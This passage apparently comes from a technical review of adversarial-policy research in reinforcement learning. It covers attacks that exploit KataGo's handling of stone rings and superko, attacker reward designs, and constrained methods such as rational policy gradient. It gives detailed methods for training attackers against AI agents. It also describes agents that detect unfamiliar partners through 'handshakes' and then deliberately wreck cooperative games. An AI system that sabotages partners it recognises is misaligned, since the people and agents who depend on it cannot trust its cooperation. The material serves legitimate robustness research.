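KataGo's developers began training it against the cyclic attack in December 2022. They started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found attacks that used other kinds of ring. The original attacker soon stopped working, and won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using 32 visits per move.

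Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng and colleagues continued the contest with two newer networks. The last column gives the attacker's total training compute as a share of the victim's.

| KataGo network | Visits per move | Win rate of the cyclic attacker trained against it | Attacker's compute |
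|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The rising win rates after May 2023 show that more of the same defence had not solved the problem by May 2024. The attacker for the May 2024 network used a larger, oblong ring. Because each attacker had a different training history, the rise does not prove that KataGo became weaker against rings. Tseng and colleagues did not test later networks, so their results do not show how well current versions of KataGo resist the attack.

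They also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. Their "gift" attacker, trained with 6% as much compute as the victim, won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a shorter account of the study, illustrates the decisive moment. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the attacker captures them. KataGo then tries to recapture, but the *superko* rule forbids this because it would repeat an earlier board position. The attacker uses the delay to revive a dead group.

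This trick relies on a special rule, but it does not seem to be another dispute over the rules, because KataGo had trained with superko rules and its input marks the moves they forbid. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. More search does reduce this attack's win rate faster than the cyclic attacks' win rates. *Adversarial policies in Go* also includes a game in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 network, which was playing without search.

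### Repeated training and a different network

These failures may have happened because KataGo practised against too few kinds of attack. Tseng and colleagues therefore alternated between training a defender and an attacker for nine rounds, starting from the June 2022 network. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to beat that attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones.

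The final attacker nevertheless won 59% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker from an early starting point that did not use rings. It developed its own cyclic attack and won 81% of its games at 512 visits, with about 5% of the defender's compute. But it won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence had made new attacks harder to extend to high search levels.

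The defender also became worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the original KataGo network when both used 4,096 visits. Training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest that finding attacks with less compute would let a defender practise against many more of them.

KataGo learned to handle the rings it practised against, but not rings of a different size or with a differently shaped group inside, which human players find no harder to deal with. These results suggest that never having seen a ring does not fully explain KataGo's losses. The network seems to learn separate responses to particular kinds of ring instead of the general idea that a ring can be captured.

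KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network's design might be responsible. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, so it might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails for larger groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that the program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

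The original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of its games against the new program at 512 visits without further training. An attacker trained against the new program won 78% at 65,536 visits. This rules out convolution as the sole cause. It is weaker evidence about how much compute an attack needs, because the new program had trained only briefly and the attacker's total compute was more than four times as large. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn how rings work. They did not test this by training the same network in another way.

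They also propose a standard for robustness that does not require knowing perfect play. A program is *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at any point in its games without hindsight, could not reliably achieve a substantially better result. This resembles regret, with an ordinary person in place of the best possible policy. Every program they attacked failed this test, because a person could have captured the group inside the ring or kept the two stones.

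### Training that aims for an equilibrium

If self-play is the cause, a different training method might remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues mention *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which repeatedly adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done. Programs based on it have beaten professional poker players, but the method is hard to apply to games as large as Go.

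*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) repeatedly trains a best response to a mixture of the policies in a collection, then adds that response to the collection. This makes the search for an attacker part of training. In Go, it could take a great deal of compute, judging by how much was needed to train the attackers in the nine-round experiment.

DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, instead penalises a policy for moving too far from a reference policy. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from circling endlessly, as can happen in rock-paper-scissors. Stratego's game tree is about $10^{175}$ times as large as Go's, so size alone does not rule out looking for an approximate equilibrium in Go.

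Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO or DeepNash's method might discover the cyclic attack during training and remove the weakness, but they did not train a Go program with either. Researchers would also have to test any such program by training new attackers against it, because KataGo's wins over strong opponents had not revealed that it could not defend a ring.

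## Paying the attacker to disturb the victim

The attackers of KataGo learned only from wins and losses, and training the one that captured rings of stones took more than 2,000 processor-days. With only one reward per game, an attacker gets little information about which of its moves helped. Researchers have therefore tried rewarding attackers for other things, such as causing a sudden change in the victim's behavior.

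In a zero-sum game, rewarding the attacker for disturbing the victim cannot create a flaw in the victim, but it can lead the attacker to pursue the wrong goal. In cooperative games and in traffic, these rewards also make it harder to tell why the victim failed.

### Paying for changes in the victim's actions

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume that self-play teaches an agent the best action in each state. An attacker should then try to push the victim away from its usual action. They add this term to the attacker's training objective:

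$$L_t = \lVert \hat a_\nu - a_\nu \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat o_\nu - o_\nu \rVert_1.$$

Here $o_\nu$ and $a_\nu$ are what the victim observed and did at the next step of a recorded game, while $\hat o_\nu$ and $\hat a_\nu$ are what it would have observed and done if the attacker had acted differently. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The attacker gains most when a small change in what the victim observes causes a large change in what it does. Since the attacker cannot inspect the victim's network, it trains one network to predict the victim's next observation and another to imitate the victim's policy.

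Wu and colleagues multiply the term at each step by a weight $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1. They set the weight with a method that estimates how strongly each input affects a network's output, so it is high when the victim's action depends mainly on the attacker.

In You Shall Not Pass, this attacker won about 60% of games, compared with 50% for the plain win-or-loss attacker. It reached 50% after 11 million training steps, while the plain attacker needed 20 million. In a simulated game of Pong, it won 100% of games, compared with 90% for the plain attacker. The plain attacker's 50% in You Shall Not Pass is far below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported, probably because they kept the best of five attackers while Wu and colleagues averaged over eight.

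Pong gives the clearer evidence of a flaw in the victim. The two players have identical roles, so a perfect player would lose no more often than it won. But the plain attacker had already exposed the flaw by winning 90% of its games, and the new term only made the flaw easier to exploit.

### A changed action need not be a worse one

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) object in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* that a larger change in the victim's actions does not necessarily make its play worse. Suppose a kicker can aim at the left corner (−1), the middle (0) or the right corner (1). It scores 90% of the time at either corner and 20% in the middle, and it normally aims left. An attacker that makes it aim right changes its action by 2 but leaves its success rate at 90%. An attacker that makes it aim at the middle changes its action by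 only 1 but lowers its success rate by 70 percentage points. The term gives the attacker twice as much reward for the first change as for the second.

The second half of the term partly answers this, because the victim's best action should usually stay the same when its observation hardly changes. But it does not help when two actions are equally good, or when a small change matters, as it sometimes can. For example, if a keeper leans slightly to one side, a good kicker should switch corners.

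The assumption that self-play teaches the best action in every state is also doubtful, because if it did, there would be no flaw to find. A victim that is about to make a mistake may benefit from a disturbance, as KataGo would have if something had stopped it from passing.

Wu and colleagues' own tests fit the objection, because the benefit depended on when the attacker was rewarded for disturbing the victim. When they kept the weight constant, so that the reward for the same disturbance was equal at every moment, the attacker did no better than the plain attacker. With randomly generated weights, it won only about 40% of games.

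Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the timing matters. They trained a selector to find 20 to 40 *critical states*, moments at which replacing the victim's action with a random one would hurt it most, and tested it in three of the humanoid games and three highway-driving scenarios. Random actions at the selected moments raised the victims' failure rate by 23 to 35 percentage points. The same number at randomly chosen moments raised it by only 3 to 6 points, so most disturbances did little harm.

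Jiang and colleagues then paid attackers for changing the victim's actions only at critical states:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R + 0.3\, c_t\,(\Delta A - \Delta O).$$

$R$ is the attacker's existing reward, and $\Delta A$ and $\Delta O$ are the changes in the victim's action and observation. The factor $c_t$ is 1 at a critical state and 0 elsewhere. Further training with this reward raised the success rate of every attacker tested by 3 to 8 points. Part of that gain could come from the further training, so the experiment needs a comparison with attackers trained for just as long without the extra term.

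This reward only reduces the problem. A random action may be harmful at a critical state where some other large change to the victim's action would be harmless. Both studies could check for this by replaying lost games and restoring the victim's undisturbed action at the moments when this term gave the attacker the most reward. If the victim still lost, the attacker had been rewarded for changes that did not affect the result.

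### Paying for the attacker's gain minus the victim's

Guo and colleagues, whose attacker jumped out of the sumo ring to force a draw, avoid guessing which actions are bad. Their attacker maximises

$$J = V_\alpha - V_\nu,$$

where $V_\alpha$ and $V_\nu$ are the expected returns of attacker and victim. The attacker must know what rewards the victim receives, but it needs neither the victim's observations nor its network.

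In a strictly zero-sum game, $V_\nu = -V_\alpha$, so $J = 2V_\alpha$ and the attacker's task is the same as before, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Any advantage from the new objective should therefore come from rewards that do not sum to zero between the two players. A useful control would repeat the comparison without those rewards. If the new attacker still won more often, the cause would be the learning method.

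In the game You Shall Not Pass, an attacker's incentives can change with its objective. A blocker that stops the runner gains 1,000 if it is still standing and 0 if it has fallen, while the runner loses 1,000 either way. If the runner crosses the line, it gains 1,000 and the blocker loses 1,000. Suppose standing up to block works 47% of the time. A blocker that maximises its own reward should lie down only if that works at least 94% of the time. If it maximises its own reward minus the runner's, the threshold drops to 63%.

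However, in the three humanoid games, Guo and colleagues' attacker behaved in much the same odd way as the plain one, although it won more often.

The largest improvement came in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. The new attacker won 98% of games, compared with 31% for the plain one. StarCraft agents earn rewards during the game as well as for the final result, and Guo and colleagues explain that an attacker can increase its own rewards with little effect on the victim's. The plain attacker may therefore have learned to collect rewards during the game instead of winning. A fairer comparison would include an attacker rewarded only for the final result.

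There is also some evidence that the StarCraft attacker was simply a better player. Hiding the attacker from the victim raised the victim's rate of wins and draws from 64% to 98% against the plain attacker, but only from 2% to 24% against the new one. So a blinded victim could still play well, and most of the new attacker's wins did not depend on the victim seeing it. After retraining against the new attacker, the victim also won 83% of games against another ordinary agent, up from 46%. In You Shall Not Pass, the same kind of retraining left the runner's results against a normal blocker almost unchanged.

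The StarCraft victim was clearly flawed, since it lost nearly every game in a contest where neither side has a built-in advantage. But the flaw may have been a general lack of skill. Testing the attacker against several ordinary agents would help show whether it was, because an attacker that won by being the better player would beat them too.

Guo and colleagues also tried their attackers on victims that had trained with different settings and starting points. Attacks that exploited a game's rules transferred better than attacks that confused the victim. This suggests that trying an attack on other victims is an easy way to test whether it is an artefact of the scoring rule, since a loophole should work against almost any victim. The test is not conclusive, because victims may share a flaw, as the Go programs did when they failed to defend rings.

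### Rewards written by a language model

Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write the attacker's reward as computer code. The model wrote four candidate rewards from a description of the game and its variables. The researchers briefly trained an attacker with each one, and the model chose the best candidate based on the training results. The researchers included that candidate and its results in the next request. The procedure took four rounds.

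The final reward for humanoid sumo has the form

$$r = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + 0.5\,r_\alpha - 0.1\,r_\nu + b - k.$$

$r_\alpha$ and $r_\nu$ are the game's own rewards for attacker and victim, so this part resembles Guo and colleagues' objective. $b$ is a bonus for winning or a penalty for losing, and $k$ is a small penalty for effort and time. $\Phi$ combines a score for standing steadily with a score for fighting well, and the fighting score gets more weight as the attacker's win rate rises.

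The table gives the attackers' success rates in percent, all from Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

| Game | Win-or-loss reward | Gain difference | Language model's reward | With critical states added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37 | 51 | 60 | 65 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51 | 74 | 80 | 85 |
| Kick and Defend | 68 | 80 | 87 | 91 |
| Highway merge | 33 | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Highway exit | 28 | 41 | 51 | 55 |
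| Highway cut-in | 27 | 33 | 51 | 54 |

The sumo code does not match Jiang and colleagues' description of the rewards as tailored to each victim's weaknesses. It rewards behavior that would help any wrestler, such as standing up, approaching the opponent, unbalancing it and staying away from the edge. This encourages the attacker to act like a normal wrestler, and the attacker may win by wrestling well. The rewards for the other two humanoid games also discourage the attacker from collapsing.

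The success rates should be compared with a baseline failure rate. In the test with random actions, victims that nobody interfered with failed in 39–43% of driving episodes. If the other cars in that test were ordinary traffic, the plain attackers in the table caused no more failures than this baseline, and the best attackers added only 13 to 17 percentage points. A fair comparison would also give the simpler rewards as many training attempts as the language model had, and keep the best result.

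### Paying for exploration

An attacker may also miss a weakness because it never tries the behaviour that would expose it. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, propose *intrinsically motivated* adversarial policies, which earn a bonus for exploring. In outline, the attacker maximises

$$J_{\text{result}}(\pi_\alpha) + \tau\, J_{\text{bonus}}(\pi_\alpha),$$

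where the first part measures success against the victim and $\tau$ sets the importance of the bonus. There are four versions of the bonus. They reward the attacker for reaching many different states, for trying policies that together cover more states, for leading the victim into risky states, or for departing from its own earlier policies. A further method adjusts the balance during training, so that the attacker does not keep exploring at the expense of winning. The experiments found that all four bonuses and the balancing method made attacks more effective in a variety of single-agent and multi-agent tasks.

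Exploration bonuses avoid the objection to action-deviation rewards because they do not treat a change in the victim's action as a success. They might also help an attacker look beyond the first weakness it finds, which the passing attacker against KataGo had almost no incentive to do. But an attacker rewarded for novelty has an extra reason to behave strangely, so its odd behaviour reveals even less about the victim.

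An attacker can also learn faster without a change to its reward. Ma and colleagues studied teams that see only part of the field. They kept the game's ordinary reward and trained a separate policy for each number of opponents the attacker might see. These policies shared some of their experience and together outperformed the standard attack in two team games. Tests of an exploration bonus should therefore also compare it with better training methods that use the same number of games.

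### One member of a team against the rest

Li and colleagues attack cooperative teams by taking control of one member. In their method, *adversarial minority influence*, the captured member tries to lead its teammates into actions that hurt the whole team. Its reward is

$$r_t = r_t^\alpha + \lambda \sum_i d\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi_\alpha}\big[p(\hat a_i \mid s_t, \tilde a, \mathbf{a}_t^\nu)\big],\ a_i^{\tau}\Big).$$

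The term $r_t^\alpha$ rewards the attacker when the team fails, for example when it loses soldiers in StarCraft. The network $p$ predicts teammate $i$'s next action from the state and everyone's current actions. The score $d$ is higher when this prediction, averaged over the attacker's possible actions $\tilde a$, is closer to a target action $a_i^\tau$. A second learning agent picks the target actions and is rewarded only for the team's failure.

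Li and colleagues use the targets to address the problem of harmless disturbance, since the attacker gets no extra reward for a change in the wrong direction. The averaging solves another problem. *Mutual information*, a common measure of influence, is high whenever two agents' actions are closely related, so an attacker can increase it by adapting to its teammates without affecting them. When Li and colleagues used mutual information as a bonus, the attacker often did worse than with no bonus, and a larger bonus made it do even worse.

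They compared attackers by how much $r^\alpha$ each earned instead of by win rate. The new method beat the plain attacker and the methods of Wu, Guo and their colleagues in 10 of 12 tasks. The 12 tasks were six StarCraft battles and six simulated robots whose joints separate agents control. In a battle of ten soldiers against eleven, the attacked team split up, arrived at different times and spread its fire over too many enemies. The attacker walked towards the enemy to be killed.

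Li and colleagues also tested ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. Under the other attacks, the captured robot drove away and the remaining nine gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one of the nine followed the captured robot.

### When a team only loses a helper

A team can fail just because a captured member stops helping. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection to Li and colleagues' work. They report that making one member act at random can be enough to greatly increase a team's failure rate, but they give no figures.

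The fall in a team's score has two parts:

$$u_{\text{full}} - u_{\text{attacked}} = (u_{\text{full}} - u_{\text{idle}}) + (u_{\text{idle}} - u_{\text{attacked}}).$$

$u_{\text{idle}}$ is the team's score when the captured member does nothing. Suppose a team wins 95% of its games when complete, 40% with one idle member and 10% under attack. Of the 85 percentage points it loses under attack, 55 come from losing a working member and 30 from what the attacker does. Li and colleagues' experiments need this control, preferably with both an idle member and a randomly acting one, because random actions may also get in the team's way.

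The objection is weaker against the comparison between attacks. Each method captured the same team member, so losing that member's help cannot by itself explain why one attack did more damage than another.

The gathering robots provide more direct evidence. Suppose the attacker's reward is the total distance between all pairs of robots. If the captured robot drives a distance $D$ away from the other nine, which stay together, the total is $9D$. If one teammate follows it, two robots are each $D$ from the other eight, so the total is $16D$. The captured robot can get the first $9D$ just by leaving, but the other $7D$ requires influencing a teammate.

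Even the second part of the formula can include harm unrelated to influence, such as blocking a teammate's path. Hiding the attacker from its teammates' observations, as Gleave and colleagues did for the runner, would help separate this harm from harm caused by influence.

### Attackers that belong to neither side

Peng and colleagues avoid the problem of the missing helper by using neutral agents, which are neither teammates nor opponents of the victim. In StarCraft, these are extra units that do not fight the victim's army, and in driving simulations, they are other cars. Peng and colleagues assume that such an attacker cannot see the victim's reward, so they list ways in which the victim could fail and add them up:

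$$R_\alpha = \sum_j w_j R_j.$$

Each $R_j$ measures progress along one path to failure, such as damage to the victim or delay in its task. The researchers choose the weights $w_j$ by hand.

Calculating these rewards requires a view of the whole game, which a bystander may not have. In a second version, a network takes only the attackers' observations as input and estimates how much each step contributed to the outcome. Peng and colleagues train it so that its estimates for a game add up to a reward that depends only on whether the victim failed. This version therefore does reward the victim's failure, but spreads the reward over the game.

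With neutral attackers present, the victims' success rate fell from at least 95% to at most 12% in four StarCraft battles and a highway scenario, and from 72% to 28% at a road junction. Peng and colleagues also compared the second version with an older type of attack reward. The second version lowered the victims' win rate by about 80 percentage points in one StarCraft battle and 90 on the highway, while the older reward lowered it by about 20 and 25. The two did equally well in the hardest battle. The version that adds up damage and delay matched the second version in some battles but did worse in an easier one. How researchers spread the reward over time may therefore matter more than which paths to failure they list.

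A neutral unit can still defeat a victim by standing in its way, so these results alone do not show that the victims played badly. Retraining provides better evidence. On one StarCraft map, retraining a victim against the attackers raised its success rate under attack from 0 to 80%, but lowered its success rate without attackers from 95% to 35%. On another map, a victim with an existing defence called PATROL won 82% of games under attack, compared with 4% for the original. Counting a win as 1, the original victims' regret was therefore roughly 0.8 or more in both cases.

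There is less evidence of this kind for the road junction, where three attacking cars surrounded one victim. Another defence raised the victim's success rate under attack only from 28% to 44%. Peng and colleagues would need to train a driver specifically against those three cars to find out how many of the remaining failures were avoidable.

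## Sabotage by attackers in cooperative games

An attacker that shares the victim's reward can lower the victim's score by refusing to work. In Overcooked, a video game that researchers use to study cooperation, two cooks put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it, and both earn the same 20 points for each dish. Lauffer and colleagues trained a cook by self-play in a small kitchen called Cramped Room, then trained a partner to minimize its score. The partner stood in front of the plate dispenser, and the pair scored nothing. The victim's regret is about zero, because no cook can deliver soup without plates.

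The same thing happens in a much smaller game that Lauffer and colleagues use to explain the problem. The victim chooses A or B while the attacker chooses C, D or E, and both receive the number in the table.

| Victim's action | Attacker plays C | Attacker plays D | Attacker plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An attacker that minimises the victim's score always plays E. The victim gets −1 whatever it does, so its regret is zero, and it would learn nothing from training against this attacker.

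### Requiring the attacker to be rational

Lauffer and colleagues call this *self-sabotage*, meaning that the attacker hurts the victim by acting against its own interest in the underlying game. To prevent it, they require the attacker's policy to be a best response to at least one policy that the other player might use:

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\alpha \in \arg\max_{\pi} u_\alpha(\pi, \pi') \ \text{ for some } \pi'.$$

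Here $\pi'$ can be any policy that could take the victim's place. Action E fails this test. If a partner plays A with probability $p$, then C earns $p$ on average and D earns $1 - p$, so the better of the two always earns at least 0.5, while E earns −1. D passes the test because it is the best reply to a partner that plays B.

Suppose the victim always plays A. The constrained attacker plays D, and the victim scores 0. The victim's regret is 1, because B would have scored 1, and it can improve by playing B more often. If both keep learning, the only stable outcome is that the victim plays A and B half the time each, which averages 0.5 against any rational partner. The victim gives up some score for this safety, since two players who had agreed on A and C would score 1 every time.

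The attacker's behaviour only has to make sense with some partner, so it does not have to be a best response to the victim. If it did, the attacker would answer A with C, the pair would score 1, and the attack would never reveal that the victim cannot cope with a partner who plays D. By playing D, the attacker gives up a point it could have earned with this victim.

The requirement changes nothing in a zero-sum game, because the policy that hurts the victim most is already a best response to the victim. Lauffer and colleagues checked this in rock-paper-scissors and found that training against an attacker behaved very similarly with and without the requirement.

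A rational attacker can still be hostile in games that are neither zero-sum nor cooperative. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 10. Going straight is the best reply to someone who swerves, so it counts as rational even against a victim that also goes straight. In Lauffer and colleagues' experiments, both the plain and the constrained attacker always went straight, and the victim had to learn to swerve.

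### How rational policy gradient works

Checking the requirement directly would mean searching through every possible partner. *Rational policy gradient*, the algorithm that Lauffer and colleagues propose, trains a suitable partner instead. This extra agent is the *manipulator*. The attacker, which they call a *base agent*, plays with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game and learns to maximise its own reward there. The manipulator learns to play in whatever way will teach the attacker habits that hurt the victim:

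$$\text{attacker: } \max_{\pi_\alpha} u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_M), \qquad \text{manipulator: } \min_{\pi_M} u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha).$$

The manipulator never plays with the victim, so its policy $\pi_M$ does not appear in the score it is trying to lower. It can affect that score only through what the attacker learns. In the small game, if the victim plays A, the manipulator should play B so that the attacker learns to play D. The manipulator cannot teach the attacker to play E, because E earns the attacker −1 with any partner.

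To work out how to adjust the manipulator, the algorithm looks ahead at what the attacker is about to learn. Each round has five steps:

1. The algorithm makes a temporary copy of the attacker.
2. The copy plays with the manipulator and takes one or more learning steps towards a higher reward.
3. The updated copy plays with the victim, and the algorithm records the victim's score.
4. The algorithm adjusts the manipulator in the direction that would have made this score lower.
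5. The real attacker takes one ordinary learning step with the adjusted manipulator.

With a single lookahead step, and writing $\theta$ for the weights of each network, the central updates are

$$\theta_\alpha' = \theta_\alpha + \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_\alpha} u_\alpha(\theta_\alpha, \theta_M), \qquad \theta_M \leftarrow \theta_M - \kappa\, \nabla_{\theta_M} u_\nu(\theta_\nu, \theta_\alpha'),$$

where $\eta$ and $\kappa$ set the size of the steps. The updated attacker $\theta_\alpha'$ depends on $\theta_M$, so the second gradient has to pass through the first learning step. It measures how a small change in the manipulator's play would change what the attacker learns, and how that would change the victim's score. Researchers call this technique *opponent shaping*. After training, they discard the manipulator and keep the attacker.

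An attacker that has only ever played with the manipulator may simply be confused when it meets the victim. A low score would then be the attacker's fault, and the manipulator could even cause such confusion deliberately. Lauffer and colleagues therefore add *partner-play regularisation*, which also rewards the attacker a little for doing well with the victim:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\ (1 - \varepsilon)\, u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_M) + \varepsilon\, u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu).$$

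They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 in Overcooked and 0.15 in a coin-collecting game. Suppose we use 0.15 in the small game, with a victim that plays A and a manipulator that plays B. The attacker then values D at 0.85 and C at 0.15, so it still learns D. If $\varepsilon$ were above 0.5, the attacker would learn C instead, and the manipulator would no longer control it.

### What the constrained attacks found

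In the coin game, two agents move around a grid and pick up red and green coins. When they meet and interact, the game draws one coin from each agent's collection, and both earn a reward of 1 if the colours match. Lauffer and colleagues ran their attacks on a version in which neither agent can see where the other is.

They tried two constrained attacks. One looks for the rational partner with whom the victim scores lowest. The other looks for regret, by training a second agent $\pi_R$ to work well with the attacker and choosing an attacker that maximises the gap

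$$u(\pi_\alpha, \pi_R) - u(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu),$$

where $u$ is the shared return. The rationality requirement matters here too. Without it, the attacker could learn to recognise the victim and sabotage the game only then, which would produce a large gap even with a perfectly sensible victim.

The table shows average scores for victims trained in five ways.

| How the victim trained | Score in training | Plain attack | Constrained attack, lowest score | Constrained attack, highest regret |
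|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a plain attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a constrained attacker | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a plain regret-seeking partner | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Against a constrained regret-seeking partner | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The plain attack doesn't help tell good victims from bad ones, because its attacker collects no coins and everyone scores 0. Training against such an attacker is just as unhelpful, and the victim in the second row never learned to play.

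The constrained attacks do distinguish between the victims, but they give conflicting results for the one trained by self-play. That victim scored 0.96 under the attack that aims for the lowest score, but only 0.16 under the regret-seeking attack. If both attackers were rational, as intended, the first could have used the second's policy and achieved a much lower score. The 0.96 therefore reflects a poor search and is weak evidence about the victim. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest-score attack finds weaknesses inconsistently. A developer who ran only that attack would have ranked the self-play victim above the one trained against a constrained attacker (0.96 against 0.88), but the regret-seeking attack reverses that order by a wide margin (0.16 against 0.72).

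In Cramped Room, the constrained attack found a weakness. The self-play cook scored 240 points, or twelve dishes, with a copy of itself. With the attacker it scored 4.6, or about one dish every four games. The cook had learned to move clockwise around its partner, and when the attacker went counterclockwise, each waited for the other to get out of the way.

Neither direction is better, and the cook could not know in advance which one its partner would choose, but that excuses only the first collision, not a whole game of standing still. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor usually work out how to pass within seconds. There is also evidence that agents can learn to adapt this way. In the original coin game, where agents can see each other, Lauffer and colleagues trained pairs that preferred different colours. When they mixed the pairs, the agents first gathered different coins, then corrected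 the mismatch by collecting a matching one.

### Sabotage that looks like diversity

Those pairs came from a constrained version of *adversarial diversity*, a method for producing agents that play the same game in different ways. Researchers want such agents as practice partners, or to test how well another agent copes with strangers. The method trains $m$ policies together to score well with copies of themselves and badly with each other:

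$$\max \sum_{i} \left( u(\pi_i, \pi_i) - \frac{\lambda}{m-1} \sum_{j \ne i} u(\pi_i, \pi_j) \right).$$

The first term is the self-play score, and the second is the *cross-play* score from pairing different policies. A low cross-play score is meant to indicate that two policies follow incompatible conventions, such as driving on the left and driving on the right.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints about which cards to play. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, found that agents can lower their score with unfamiliar partners without learning a new convention. The agents learned to detect when they were playing with a stranger and then ruined the game on purpose, for instance by playing cards that could not legally extend any pile.

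Cui and colleagues solve this by making the learner choose each action without knowing who its partner is. At every step of training, the partner is an existing agent with probability $\lambda$ and a copy of the learner otherwise. With the existing agent, the reward changes sign, so the learner gains when the team does badly. The algorithm also redraws the hidden cards to fit a history in which that agent had been the partner all along.

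A short calculation shows why this discourages sabotage. An action that costs the team $c$ points with either partner has an expected reward of

$$-(1-\lambda)\,c + \lambda\, c = -(1 - 2\lambda)\,c,$$

which is a loss whenever $\lambda$ is below one half. An action that helps with a copy but hurts with the existing agent still pays, and such actions are what a different convention consists of.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* that redrawing the hidden cards doesn't work in games where both players can see everything, because there is nothing to reinterpret and the agent can tell from the position that its partner is a stranger. They call the signals that agents use to recognise each other *handshakes*. Their method, CoMeDi, includes training games that start in cross-play and switch to self-play partway through, so an agent that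 wrecks the kitchen during cross-play then has to work in it during self-play.

Lauffer and colleagues argue that hiding the partner's identity can't solve the problem, because sabotage may pay even when the agent has no idea who its partner is. Suppose two teams follow incompatible conventions and score 1 among themselves and 0 when mixed. One player then discovers an action that scores 0.9 instead of 1 with its own partner, and −1 instead of 0 with the other team. The action is worse with everybody. But if the reward changes sign with probability $\lambda$, switching to it changes the player's expected reward by

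$$-0.1\,(1-\lambda) + \lambda = 1.1\,\lambda - 0.1,$$

which is positive once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.09. The rationality requirement rules the action out at any $\lambda$, because another action does better with every partner.

They also compared the methods in Cramped Room.

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
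| Adversarial diversity with rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

Videos show that agents trained with the first two methods stand in front of the plate dispenser when they meet an unfamiliar partner, although the methods seem to have found incompatible ways of cooking. To make sabotage easier to detect, Lauffer and colleagues changed the coin game so that both agents lost 0.1 points for every step that either spent in one corner. CoMeDi's agents learned to go to that corner in cross-play, while agents trained with rational policy gradient avoided it.

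Lauffer and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that Cramped Room contains very little genuine diversity, and that agents score badly together there only if something rewards them for sabotage. Their own attack contradicts the second conclusion, because the self-play cook scored almost nothing with a partner that moved in the opposite direction, even though clockwise and counterclockwise are both reasonable. The agents in the last row probably scored 240 together because they had trained together and learned to adapt. A high cross-play score within such a group doesn't show that every sensible pair of cooks would score well together.

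The constrained method trained more adaptable agents in several kitchens. In a layout called Forced Coordination, where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, they worked almost perfectly with any partner in the receiving role, while self-play agents often scored close to zero with partners trained by other methods. In simplified versions of Hanabi, however, self-play with more randomness did about as well. The result was worse in the unseen-partner coin game, where the agent trained with constrained diversity scored 0.98 in training but only 0.25 against the regret-seeking attack, little better than self-play's 0.16.

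### A loophole in the rationality requirement

Taken literally, the requirement allows some of the sabotage it is meant to prevent. In the coin game, if a possible partner never picks up a coin, the team scores 0 whatever the other agent does. Every policy is then a best response to that partner, including never picking up a coin, so the plain attacker counts as rational. Action E in the small game fails the requirement only because it is strictly worse than some alternative with every partner. Refusing to collect coins is never better than collecting them, but it passes because it does equally well with a partner who also refuses.

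Rational policy gradient avoided this outcome in the experiments, possibly because of partner-play regularisation. When the manipulator is idle, the attacker has no reason to prefer any behaviour, so even a small reward for cooperating with the victim can determine what the attacker learns. But this protection comes from the training procedure, not the definition, and Lauffer and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee that the procedure produces a rational attacker.

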